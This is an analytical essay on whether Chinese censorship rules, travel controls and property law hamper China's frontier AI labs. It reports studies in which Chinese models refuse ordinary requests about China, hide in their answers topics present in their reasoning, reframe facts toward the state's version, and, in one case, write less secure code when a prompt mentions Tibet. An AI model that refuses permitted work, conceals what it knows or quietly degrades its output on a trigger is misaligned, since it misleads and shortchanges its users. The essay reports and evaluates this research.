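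They mainly discuss how China acquires foreign technology, which they think it does mostly by legal means. They think its combination of foreign models and domestic research is effective, and they doubt that the Party will change course, because liberalizing would be too risky for it. This is a stronger argument for China's ability to keep up than for its ability to lead.

In a June 2024 speech, Xi Jinping also acknowledged shortcomings in China's "original innovation capabilities" and blamed them on foreign control over technologies and a lack of top scientific talent, according to Williams (2025) in *Winning the Defining Contest*. Seven months later DeepSeek released R1, which Williams takes as proof that resourceful Chinese researchers will innovate. R1 involved inventive engineering, but OpenAI had already shown with o1 that a language model could be trained to reason at length.

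### From patents and faces to language models

*AI-tocracy* is the only one of these studies about AI, but language models fit its two conditions less well than facial recognition does. The police have pictures and identity records that a firm can't get elsewhere, but no comparable store of text that would teach a model to prove theorems or write software. The government can still help in other ways, for instance as a customer of Z.ai or as a source of capital and compute.

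Language models are also both useful and risky for the Party, because officials can use them to monitor what people write, and people can use them to write things that officials don't like. Chen Yixin listed six AI risks in September 2026, and the first was the threat to political and ideological security. Facial recognition cameras don't pose this problem, so the state has less reason to hold them back.

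A facial-recognition firm can turn one police contract into ten small products, whereas a frontier lab puts most of its effort into a few very large models. So an increase in the number of Chinese AI applications would be weak evidence that the best Chinese model had caught up with the best American one.

The Google study could imply that the block harms language model research either more or less than other work. This research is close to science, where the block did the most harm, but leading Chinese researchers have many collaborators, and well-connected inventors lost less. Researchers can also now ask a language model, instead of Google as in 2014, to find and explain work from an unfamiliar field. Chinese models can do this as well or nearly as well as American ones, so blocking search engines should do less harm than it did then.

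Losing the best coding models might matter more now. Researchers could use Alibaba's ban on Anthropic's tools to test this, by comparing its engineers' output before and after July 10, 2026 with that of engineers at Chinese companies that had no such ban. The comparison would be imperfect, because some of Alibaba's staff may have kept using Claude secretly, but it would address the question much more directly than patents from 2014 do.

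The findings about department heads probably apply least to private labs. An engineer who disagrees with a manager at Moonshot can look for a job at a rival, and managers have to produce a model that works. Within universities, the effect is probably smaller in computer science than in the social sciences. Of 38 recent cases in which Chinese universities removed scholars for political reasons, only three involved natural scientists. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that heads had more influence in disciplines that suffered worse persecution during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when science and engineering suffered less than the humanities and social sciences. However, that pattern falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and even political science showed little effect.

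The study becomes more relevant if the state becomes more involved in running AI labs. Officials who fund a lab, or hold votes on its board, could draw its researchers toward their own preferred projects, much as a dean does. The lab might gain from their support if they chose well, as professors' citations rose under more productive heads, but its staff would have good career reasons to follow them even if they chose badly.

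## Do censorship rules make Chinese models less capable?

Content rules apply to companies and their products, so they could slow Chinese AI even if every engineer felt free to speak. The rules might remove useful knowledge or skills from a model, or take up its developers' time and money. Researchers have repeatedly measured political censorship in Chinese models, but they have rarely tested whether it makes the models worse at other tasks.

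### What a developer must do before launch

A company has to file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes two steps. The company first registers the algorithm, which is probably a formality. Officials then test the model itself, which can take months or longer, and the developer has to make changes before they approve it. An app that calls a model already on file needs only a local registration.

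By early 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved only 40 models and applications. The total rose to 302 by January 2025 and 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the CAC's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had registered locally. So the process lets many products through, although these totals leave out companies that gave up or are still waiting.

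Since November 2025, developers have also had a national standard to follow, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). They should sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, and filter the data they keep. To test the finished model, they need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. They also need at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

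The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by training the model to avoid China altogether. After launch, the company has to screen what users type, suspend people who repeatedly enter banned material, and employ staff to monitor the service. The standard's assessment methods call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

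In practice the demands may be heavier. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gave figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 refusal questions. About half of the refusal questions concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. Woo later reported in the Journal that specialized agencies now help AI companies pass the test.

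Much of the standard has little to do with politics. Its 31 risks include pornography, age discrimination and leaked trade secrets, and some of its most demanding provisions are about privacy. Before training on personal information, a developer should get consent from each person concerned or have another legal basis. That would be almost impossible for text gathered from across the internet. Georgetown's CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so they could have objected to anything they considered unworkable.

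### How the 2023 rules became narrower

The CAC's first draft rules for chatbots, from April 2023, looked much more threatening to developers. They would have required all training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values", according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Early Chinese models relied on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia. The report estimates that training without data from the wider internet would have set Chinese companies back by months.

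The draft itself was less explicit. In the translation by Stanford's DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), the clause on socialist values covers what a model generates. The article on training data requires developers to guarantee that the data is accurate, objective and diverse, and that it doesn't infringe intellectual property. However, Recorded Future takes "objective" here to mean in line with the government's views, so a strict regulator could have used the article to much the same effect.

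Readers also disagreed about what the draft covered. In DigiChina's translation, it applies to research and development of generative AI products as well as to public services. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023), a lawyers' commentary, describes it as covering only services "provided to the public in mainland China". The Chinese sentence seems to allow either reading.

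Article 2 of the Chinese central government's final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Providers no longer had to guarantee accurate data, as the draft had required, but only to take effective measures to improve it. The final text also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan. A Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

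The exemption is limited, because a company that serves the public is still responsible for its training data. If a lab trains a model purely for research and puts it in an app a year later, it has to account for data the model has already learned from. A lab that expects to launch a product therefore has a reason to filter its data from the start.

### Where censorship enters a model

Developers can censor a model at three stages, which carry different risks for its abilities.

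| Stage | What the developer does | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text | Drops some sources and filters the rest | Knowledge, and perhaps skills that depend on it |
| Fine-tuning, when the developer shapes how the model answers | Trains it to refuse some questions and give approved answers to others | Needless refusals, false answers, staff time |
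| Filters around the finished model | Scans questions and answers for banned words or subjects | Blocked conversations and running costs, but no change to the model itself |

Pretraining is the most worrying stage, since a model can't use what it never learned. How much it loses depends on how the banned material is spread across sources. If 1% of an online encyclopedia's content is banned, it passes the 5% test, so the developer deletes only the articles on forbidden subjects and the model still learns chemistry from the rest. But if 6% of the posts on a discussion forum are banned, the developer has to give up the whole forum, including thousands of harmless posts about programming.

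Some labs seem to build a capable model first and restrain it later. Recorded Future cites a July 2024 Financial Times interview in which an employee of a Beijing startup said the company's foundation model was "very, very uninhibited", so security filtering was extremely important. Other companies add a separate layer that catches sensitive answers as the model produces them and replaces them with refusals. Neither approach necessarily stops engineers from experimenting with the original model inside the lab.

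*Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early test by Yu for ChinaTalk, compared several models on their Chinese platforms with less censored versions on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. When asked whether China has the rule of law, Alibaba's Qianwen gave a fairly coherent answer on Hugging Face but produced nonsense on the Chinese platform, including the phrase "the rule of Frosty". Yu saw a trade-off between control and the quality of open-ended answers, but found the best Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. The test used only a few questions, and some models changed their answers when Yu asked again.

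### How much the models suppress

Larger studies have confirmed that Chinese models censor political subjects. Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to four Chinese models and five others, and recorded how often each refused, how long its answers were and whether they were completely inaccurate. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, especially on subjects sensitive in China.

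*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) looked for subtler omissions by asking DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could check whether a topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. This happened for 72 topics (about 11%). Another 12 (1.9%) produced an error message or no response. Topics in law, politics and history were suppressed most, while the 22 topics in technology and science showed no suppression.

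Counting keywords is a crude method, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or repeat the keywords and leave out everything important. But the comparison shows that R1 could still discuss many of the subjects it avoided. At least in those cases, DeepSeek's data filters had not removed the knowledge, and the censorship came later.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found a similar gap between what models can recognize and what they will do. They gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version about China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The models could tell criticism from mobilization,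 but often refused both. The strictest models weren't the hardest to trick into answering.

Models can refuse less often without becoming less censored. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that describe images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, the models refused less often but gave the government's version of events more often. For instance, a model might describe the photograph of a man blocking tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds of getting the government's version, in both Chinese and non-Chinese models.

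The national standard's limit on needless refusals could be pushing developers in this direction, although Yang and colleagues didn't test that. The four Qwen models also differed in size and design. All had nine billion parameters or fewer, so Alibaba's largest models may behave differently.

Chinese rules also don't explain every political refusal. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, most of them Western, and found some political censorship in most of the seven. They counted a refusal as censorship if the model also declined a neutral question about whether it could discuss the subject, so their count may include ordinary caution. In one of their examples, though, Qwen 2.5 refused a sensitive request about China but complied with a similar one about France.

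### Does suppression make a model worse at other things?

These studies measure what models will say about politics, so they provide almost no evidence about ability in mathematics or programming. A model that gives a false account of a massacre is a poor source of history, but it may still be an excellent coding assistant.

DeepSeek filtered "contentious content," including values influenced by regional cultures, out of the pretraining data for V2, a 2024 model. It reported in its paper on V2 that the model did slightly worse on tests tied to particular cultures as a result. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, V2 matched or beat competitors such as the French model Mixtral in most subjects but lagged on a set of moral questions that DeepSeek associated with American values. Recorded Future treats this as an admission that compliance hurt performance. The loss is narrow, though, and V2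 and Mixtral differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the filter's effect.

The American search company Perplexity came closer to a controlled test in February 2025, when it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer political questions factually. For the training, its staff identified about 300 subjects that the Party censors and gathered some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. They reported that in their own tests, R1 1776 performed about as well as the original on standard mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

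Removing R1's refusals didn't raise its scores, which suggests that the refusals did little to limit its reasoning. But if DeepSeek's earlier training had damaged some ability, teaching the model to discuss Tiananmen wouldn't necessarily repair it. This retraining also can't restore anything that DeepSeek removed from the pretraining data. Perplexity chose and ran the tests itself, and it wanted to offer customers an uncensored model that was just as capable.

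CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, found in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when requests included some politically sensitive details. Its researchers gave R1 programming tasks with and without details about the customer. Without those details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for the banned religious movement Falun Gong in about 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

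CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be an accidental result of R1's training than deliberate sabotage. Training a model to treat certain names as dangerous may have affected how it handles any request that contains them. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it has an interest in publicizing such flaws, and other changes to a prompt can also make a model's code worse. Even so, this is the best evidence that political training can affect technical work. The harm appeared when a prompt contained a trigger. Few programming tasks contain one, so the harm would hardly affect scores on a general coding benchmark. It might matter more for an AI agent that reads thousands of company files, some of which mention Tibet or Taiwan.

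A better experiment would train two models with the same method and amount of compute, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then compare them on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. No Chinese lab appears to have published such an experiment. A small version would be fairly cheap, but a lab has little reason to publicize any capability its models lose by complying with censorship rules.

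### Delay, money and the frontier

The time and money spent on compliance are easier to see. Developers have to keep their question banks and keyword lists up to date, pay people to review training examples, and repeat their safety assessments after major updates. A large company can spread the expense over many products, while a startup has fewer people to do the work. When Z.ai applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors of the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it couldn't be sure regulators would always find it compliant. Companies have to disclose many risks when they sell shares, so the warning doesn't show how much Z.ai spends on compliance or whether its models are less capable as a result.

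The best-known delay is Apple's. In July, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Apple could go ahead with its AI features in China and was expected to use Baidu and Alibaba as partners. In October, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that the features were still unavailable there, nearly two years after Apple launched them elsewhere. Content rules may not have been the main cause, because Apple is a foreign company that depends on Chinese partners. A Chinese lab with its own model and experience of the approval process should usually move faster.

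Waiting for approval can also make Chinese models look further behind than they are. If a lab finishes a model in March but can't launch it until June, anyone comparing launch dates will mistake the three-month wait for a lack of capability. The delay does some harm, because the lab earns less and gets less feedback from users, but its engineers can keep working on the next model.

Recorded Future concluded in May 2025 that the rules probably weaken and delay models intended for the public, but are unlikely to impede frontier advances. The exemption for private research supports this view. So does the direct evidence on capability, since the known losses are small or limited to sensitive subjects.

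But the same companies often do both kinds of work. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all offer chatbots to the public, and a lab with too few chips will hesitate to train a second, unfiltered model just for research. Recorded Future accepts that teams that launch public products, or expect to, probably lose some capability. Its judgment rests mainly on the wording of the rules and a few anecdotes. It also came before the national standard took effect, so it couldn't reflect any loss of capability from following the final version.

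The rules could also become stricter. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten ideological control when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success made them more confident about technology, but the weak economy gives them a reason not to burden the industry. In December 2025 the government proposed rules for chatbots that behave like human companions, and The Star reports that the draft would again have limited training to government-approved information. The Cyberspace Administration of China listed one humanlike service among the 133 new filings for September and October 2026, so companies can get such products approved. It isn't clear how much they have to change their training data to get that approval.

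## How do travel limits affect China's AI researchers?

China reportedly requires leading researchers at private AI companies to get official permission before they travel abroad. Since September 2026, a regulation has also let ministries stop people who break technology export rules from leaving the country.

Travel approval and exit bans are different controls, though news reports often confuse them. A person who needs travel approval must ask an employer or a government office before a trip. An exit ban is a formal decision that a named person may not leave the country, and border officers enforce it.

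### From passports to family trips

The first reports of travel limits were about DeepSeek. In March 2025, about two months after the release of R1, the American news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports and that some staff couldn't travel abroad freely. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the start of the controls to early 2026 instead. It may mean when the government stepped in, although it also describes researchers handing their passports to their employers.

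By May 2026 the controls had reached other companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring people at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for foreign trips if the agencies considered their work on advanced AI strategically important. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* lists startup founders, researchers and executives among those affected, and says it was unclear how widely the measures applied within the industry.

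On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered some families. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of that report. The measure isn't a blanket ban, and it may not apply to every restricted researcher's family. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that officials plan to extend the controls to more people over time.

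Most of what outsiders know about travel approval comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the May report. Other outlets have largely repeated Bloomberg, so the number of articles doesn't show how reliable the story is.

The reports do fit an older pattern, though. China has for years required nuclear scientists, researchers at leading universities and executives of state-owned companies to get permission to travel, according to 헤럴드경제's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that after many senior executives left state-owned rare-earth producers, authorities in parts of the country also began to make the relatives of core staff apply well before a foreign trip. Employees in key posts had to tell the Party in advance if their children planned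 to study abroad.

The older travel rules for universities and state firms didn't cover many of China's best AI specialists, who built their careers at large private technology companies or startups after ChatGPT appeared.

### What Order No. 841 allows

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841, a regulation from China's cabinet, in July 2026, and it took effect on September 15. Much of it has little to do with AI. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) mentions safety warnings for tourists, application requirements and rules for visa agents.

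Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), as translated in Sinocism, lets officials bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have been detained for document fraud or illegal border crossings, or if they commit offenses abroad that endanger national security. Those bans last from six months to three years. A separate clause covers citizens who break the rules on export control, technology trade "or other regulations" in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another department of the State Council decides on these bans, and the clause sets no time limit.

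Under Article 6, the department must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis, and how to seek redress. It can skip the notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Technology cases will often involve national security, so the exception could cover many of them. Someone might then learn of a ban only at the airport. *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) raises this possibility but does not press it, because no real cases have appeared yet.

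The official reason for tighter exit rules is that some people had left China and then illegally transferred technology, according to a Q&A on the regulation carried by the trading platform Webull. The Cyberspace Administration said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

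Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that the technology clause applies only to someone who has committed a violation, and that officials can't stop people from leaving the country solely because of their occupation or employer. On this reading, officials couldn't stop a researcher from leaving just for working at DeepSeek.

But an AI researcher could easily commit a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They say companies should pay particular attention to fields such as AI and to situations such as a core team moving overseas or an employee joining a foreign competitor. The clause also requires only that a violation "may endanger" security, which a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times takes to mean that the authorities will act before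 any harm is done.

CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis from a Japanese export-control body, reads the order more broadly, saying Article 4 gives officials a clear legal basis for barring people who may threaten national security, even if they haven't broken a specific export rule. The wording of the technology clause supports Song and Guan's narrower reading. However, the order adds to an older exit and entry law that already lets officials act on the vaguer ground of harm to national security and interests. The legal scholar Cheng Xiezhong says legislators can't list every situation that could cause such harm, and that the order names one of them. Officials might therefore still use the older law when they can't point to a violation. In March 2026, six months before the order took effect, Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of the AI startup Manus from leaving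 the country.

### The rule and the practice

The reported travel approvals work quite differently from the order.

| | Travel approval, as reported | Exit ban under the technology clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | People doing strategically important AI or chip work, and some of their relatives | Chinese citizens who have broken export-control, technology-trade or similar rules |
| What triggers it | The importance of the person's work | A violation that may endanger industrial or technological security |
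| Who decides | Employers or government agencies | The commerce ministry or another State Council department |
| Written reasons | No known requirement | Required, with exceptions for national security, criminal investigations and similar matters |
| How long it lasts | Unknown | No fixed limit |

Some people need travel approval because of their jobs, but Song and Guan say the order does not allow exit bans on that basis. The approval requirement also covers spouses and children, whom Article 4 doesn't mention. Under an informal system, a researcher may have no written decision to challenge. An engineer whose employer is holding their passport can't travel, even if the law allows it.

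Song and Guan write that a public official's failure to get an employer's approval is generally an internal matter, and that border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it. An employer's permission also doesn't protect anyone from an exit ban. This distinction between an employer's approval and a formal restriction should also apply to engineers at private labs, though few engineers would want to risk ignoring a government refusal.

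The two controls could also work together. A company can hold the passports of its current staff, but it has much less power over someone who has resigned. Observers cited by Asia Times suggest Beijing may have tightened its rules because of this gap. Officials can also impose an exit ban on a former employee if they find a violation.

Other countries also restrict what researchers can pass on. Under American "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it. Japan has similar rules. But Hamamoto found that neither country has an equivalent power to stop people who hold the technology from leaving.

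There is no known case of officials using the technology clause against an AI researcher. On November 6, seven weeks after the order took effect, Hamamoto looked for cases of any kind and found none, nor any detailed rules on how the commerce ministry will apply it. Hamamoto's company sells export-control software, so it has a reason to look closely and no reason to understate the order's effects. But seven weeks is a short time, and cases could stay secret, because officials don't always have to notify the person and anyone they stop has good reason not to talk to reporters. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses its "wide remit" only once there are cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

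### Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

The effect of these limits depends on how much Chinese labs rely on people who move between countries, and they rely on them much less than they used to. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The share who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, and the share working there rose from 11% to 28%.

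If we assume that almost everyone in the sample who worked in China had also studied there, the share of Chinese-educated authors working in China rose from 38% (11 ÷ 29) to 60% (28 ÷ 47). The assumption makes both figures slightly too high, but the increase is large. China was keeping or winning back a much larger share of its researchers before the reported controls on private labs began, so better jobs in China are a likelier explanation than travel limits.

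DeepSeek depends especially on people who trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them briefly. A lab can evidently do excellent work with staff who have little foreign experience, so travel limits may harm DeepSeek less than they would have harmed a Chinese lab ten years ago.

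Chinese AI researchers who settle in the United States tend to stay. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading ones who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. If the new controls lead a young researcher to emigrate, China probably won't get that person back soon.

Figures based on NeurIPS papers leave out engineers who publish little, including some who know the most about training large models. All three studies also cover careers from before the government's 2026 measures, so they can't show the effect of those measures.

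### What the limits could do to research

The case for travel limits is that they help Chinese labs keep both skills and secrets. A senior researcher at Moonshot or DeepSeek knows which expensive experiments failed, how the team prepares its data, and what the next model will look like. An American company could learn much of this by hiring that person.

But travel limits also reduce researchers' contact with people abroad. Researchers can still read foreign papers in Beijing, but conferences matter more for what people don't publish, such as hunches about new methods and accounts of what went wrong. A lab trying to lead would miss those conversations more than a lab trying to catch up. Zheng and Wang found that China's block on Google hurt inventors with many collaborators less, and travel limits could weaken that protection. Junior staff can still attend some conferences and senior staff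 can join video calls, but people will probably share less on a recorded call than over dinner.

The controls may also discourage people from coming back. Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent and brought experience of an American frontier lab. Someone considering the same move now has to ask whether they could leave again and whether their spouse could visit family abroad without permission. A lab can't easily replace people who have that experience with graduates who have never worked elsewhere.

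The travel controls apply once the state considers someone important, so the safest time for younger researchers to leave is before that happens. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between working in China and going abroad, and heise online warned that the policy could backfire. Some might instead stay in China and choose less sensitive work, which would also hurt frontier labs but wouldn't appear in emigration figures.

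The balance could change over time. Suppose the controls prevent ten senior researchers a year from leaving but lead thirty graduate students to emigrate who would otherwise have stayed. In the first year, the labs gain because they keep ten people who already know how to build a frontier model. A few years later, they begin to feel the loss of the students, some of whom would have become senior researchers. Nobody knows the real numbers, and if few students react to the controls, the labs could keep gaining.

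Travel approval could also make researchers more careful about what they say. Someone who needs an official's permission to attend a conference or take a family holiday has a reason not to annoy officials. This could make researchers at private labs afraid to speak, though evidence of such fear there has so far been hard to find. The explanation is plausible, but none of the reports describes a researcher who kept quiet to get a trip approved.

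It is too early to tell which of these effects is largest. Officials began requiring private-sector AI staff to get approval for travel in early 2026, and reportedly extended the requirement to families only about two months ago. No one appears to have published a count of AI researchers who left China or returned during 2026. Such a count would also reflect the effects of American visa policy, pay and the success of Chinese labs.

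Travel limits will probably affect conference attendance and joint papers with foreign colleagues first, perhaps within a year. Where new graduates go will take longer to change. If the limits are driving people away, more graduates will probably leave China from fields close to frontier AI than from fields such as civil engineering, where the state has less reason to keep them. It would be more worrying for China if fewer researchers with experience at American frontier labs returned, since even a few of them can matter a great deal to a lab.

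## Can the Chinese state legally take a company's technology without paying?

Chinese law gives the state no general right to take a company's technology for free. The main laws that let it take private property also require it to pay compensation. But lawmakers wrote these rules with land, trucks and warehouses in mind. If officials copy an AI model, the company still has the original and may have very little to claim compensation for.

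Chinese law distinguishes expropriation from requisition, though news reports often mix them up. Expropriation (*zhengshou*) is a compulsory transfer of ownership to the state. Requisition (*zhengyong*) is compulsory use of property, which the owner normally gets back afterward.

### What the state can take in peacetime

Article 13 of the Constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition citizens' private property in the public interest, if it follows the law and pays compensation. The article doesn't define the public interest or set a standard for the payment. It also mentions only citizens, not companies. Chinese courts can't overturn a decision for violating the Constitution, so a company has to rely on more specific laws.

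Article 117 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires fair and reasonable compensation whenever the state expropriates or requisitions immovable or movable property. Article 243 allows expropriation in the public interest, but only of land, buildings and other immovable property. Article 245 also lets officials requisition movable property in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics, but they must return it afterwards and compensate the owner. A 2025 law on the private economy also requires fair and reasonable compensation for private companies.

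An AI model is not land, and it isn't clearly movable property either, because the Civil Code treats trade secrets as intellectual property (Article 123) and leaves the protection of data to other laws (Article 127). So Article 243 gives officials no power to expropriate a model, and the guarantee in Article 117 may not cover one.

Under the Legislation Law, only the national legislature can make rules for taking property that the state doesn't own, unless it authorizes the State Council to make them. No Chinese statute appears to provide for expropriating model weights (the trained parameters) or other trade secrets in peacetime. A ministry that simply declared itself the owner of Moonshot's latest model would probably be breaking Chinese law.

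### What changes in a mobilization

The state has much wider powers during a national defense mobilization, the legal process that turns civilian people, property and industry to military use. Article 47 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) lets the state mobilize all or part of the country when its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests are threatened. Article 51 then lets it expropriate or requisition equipment, facilities, vehicles, premises and other property. Governments at the county level or above must fairly and reasonably compensate owners for their direct economic losses.

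A separate National Defense Mobilization Law, passed in 2010, sets out the procedure. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a revised version on August 28, 2026, and People's Daily published it in September. It took effect on October 1. The April 2026 draft shows how the system is meant to work, but the legislature changed the compensation chapter before passing the law, so the final terms may differ.

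In the draft, the Standing Committee decides on a mobilization and the president issues the order. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, carry it out. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, these two bodies can act before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. Military units then say what they need. If reserves can't supply it in time, a government at county level or above requisitions it, registers it and gives the owner a receipt.

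The Standing Committee's vote is probably a weak check. According to *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis by the Polish think tank OSW, the revision strengthens the Party's and Xi Jinping's direct control so much that state bodies effectively have no part in the decision. Thorne told a US congressional commission in *China’s National Defense Mobilization System* (2024) that the mobilization system also covers non-war emergencies.

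| Law | When it applies | Who decides | What it covers | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 13 | Public interest | Left to other laws | Citizens' private property | Required, with no standard |
| Civil Code, Articles 117 and 243 (expropriation) | Public interest | Authorities named in other laws | Land, buildings and other immovable property | Fair and reasonable |
| Civil Code, Articles 117 and 245 (requisition) | Emergencies such as disasters and epidemics | Authorities named in other laws | Immovable and movable property | Return, plus fair and reasonable compensation |
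| National Defense Law, Article 51 | Mobilization | The state; county-level or higher governments pay | Equipment, facilities, vehicles, premises and other property | Fair and reasonable, for direct economic losses |
| Mobilization law, April 2026 draft | Mobilization, when reserves fall short | The Standing Committee orders mobilization; county-level or higher governments requisition | "Civilian resources" | Return, plus fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses and for items lost or beyond repair |

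China does not appear to have issued a mobilization order since the original law took effect in 2010, so there is no precedent for how officials would value an AI model. The draft does let the armed forces requisition civilian resources for exercises or training without such an order, under separate rules made by the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

### Did the 2026 revision add expropriation?

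In September 2026, the American think tank Institute for the Study of War reported that the revised law lets the government "expropriate" private property instead of requisitioning it, which implied more permanent control. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* repeated the report and quoted Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security company, calling the new law a "blank check".

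Expropriation is new to the mobilization law. The relevant chapter covered only requisition in both the 2010 text and the April draft. The final version adds expropriation and keeps requisition, according to 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), a Taiwanese comparison of the old and new laws. The official summary, China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), also lists both powers.

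Before the revision, Article 51 of the 2020 National Defense Law already allowed the state to expropriate property in a mobilization. But the detailed procedure, which was in another law, covered only requisition. The revision therefore probably makes expropriation easier to carry out.

The revision also broadens the grounds for mobilization. The 2010 law covered threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. The revision adds threats to development interests, a term already in the National Defense Law since 2020. 愛傳媒 takes these to include overseas interests, economic growth and the security of technology supply chains. On that reading, Beijing could argue that American chip restrictions are enough to justify a mobilization. OSW judges that the revision is not revolutionary but significantly expands the state's ability to mobilize resources quickly, including digital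 ones, which seems about right.

The changes alarmed Taiwanese businesspeople with assets on the mainland. China's Taiwan Affairs Office told them not to worry, because expropriation and requisition have clear legal conditions and procedures, ETtoday reported. *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in the state-run Global Times, argued in its headline that "only those with something to hide feel threatened". Clear procedures would help an AI lab less than the owner of a ship or a factory, because it is less clear what it means to take a lab's technology and give it back.

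### Are model weights "civilian resources"?

Under the April draft, governments can requisition only "civilian resources". The draft defines these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that people and organizations own or use for production, services or daily life. The Chinese word for materials, *wuzi*, normally means physical goods.

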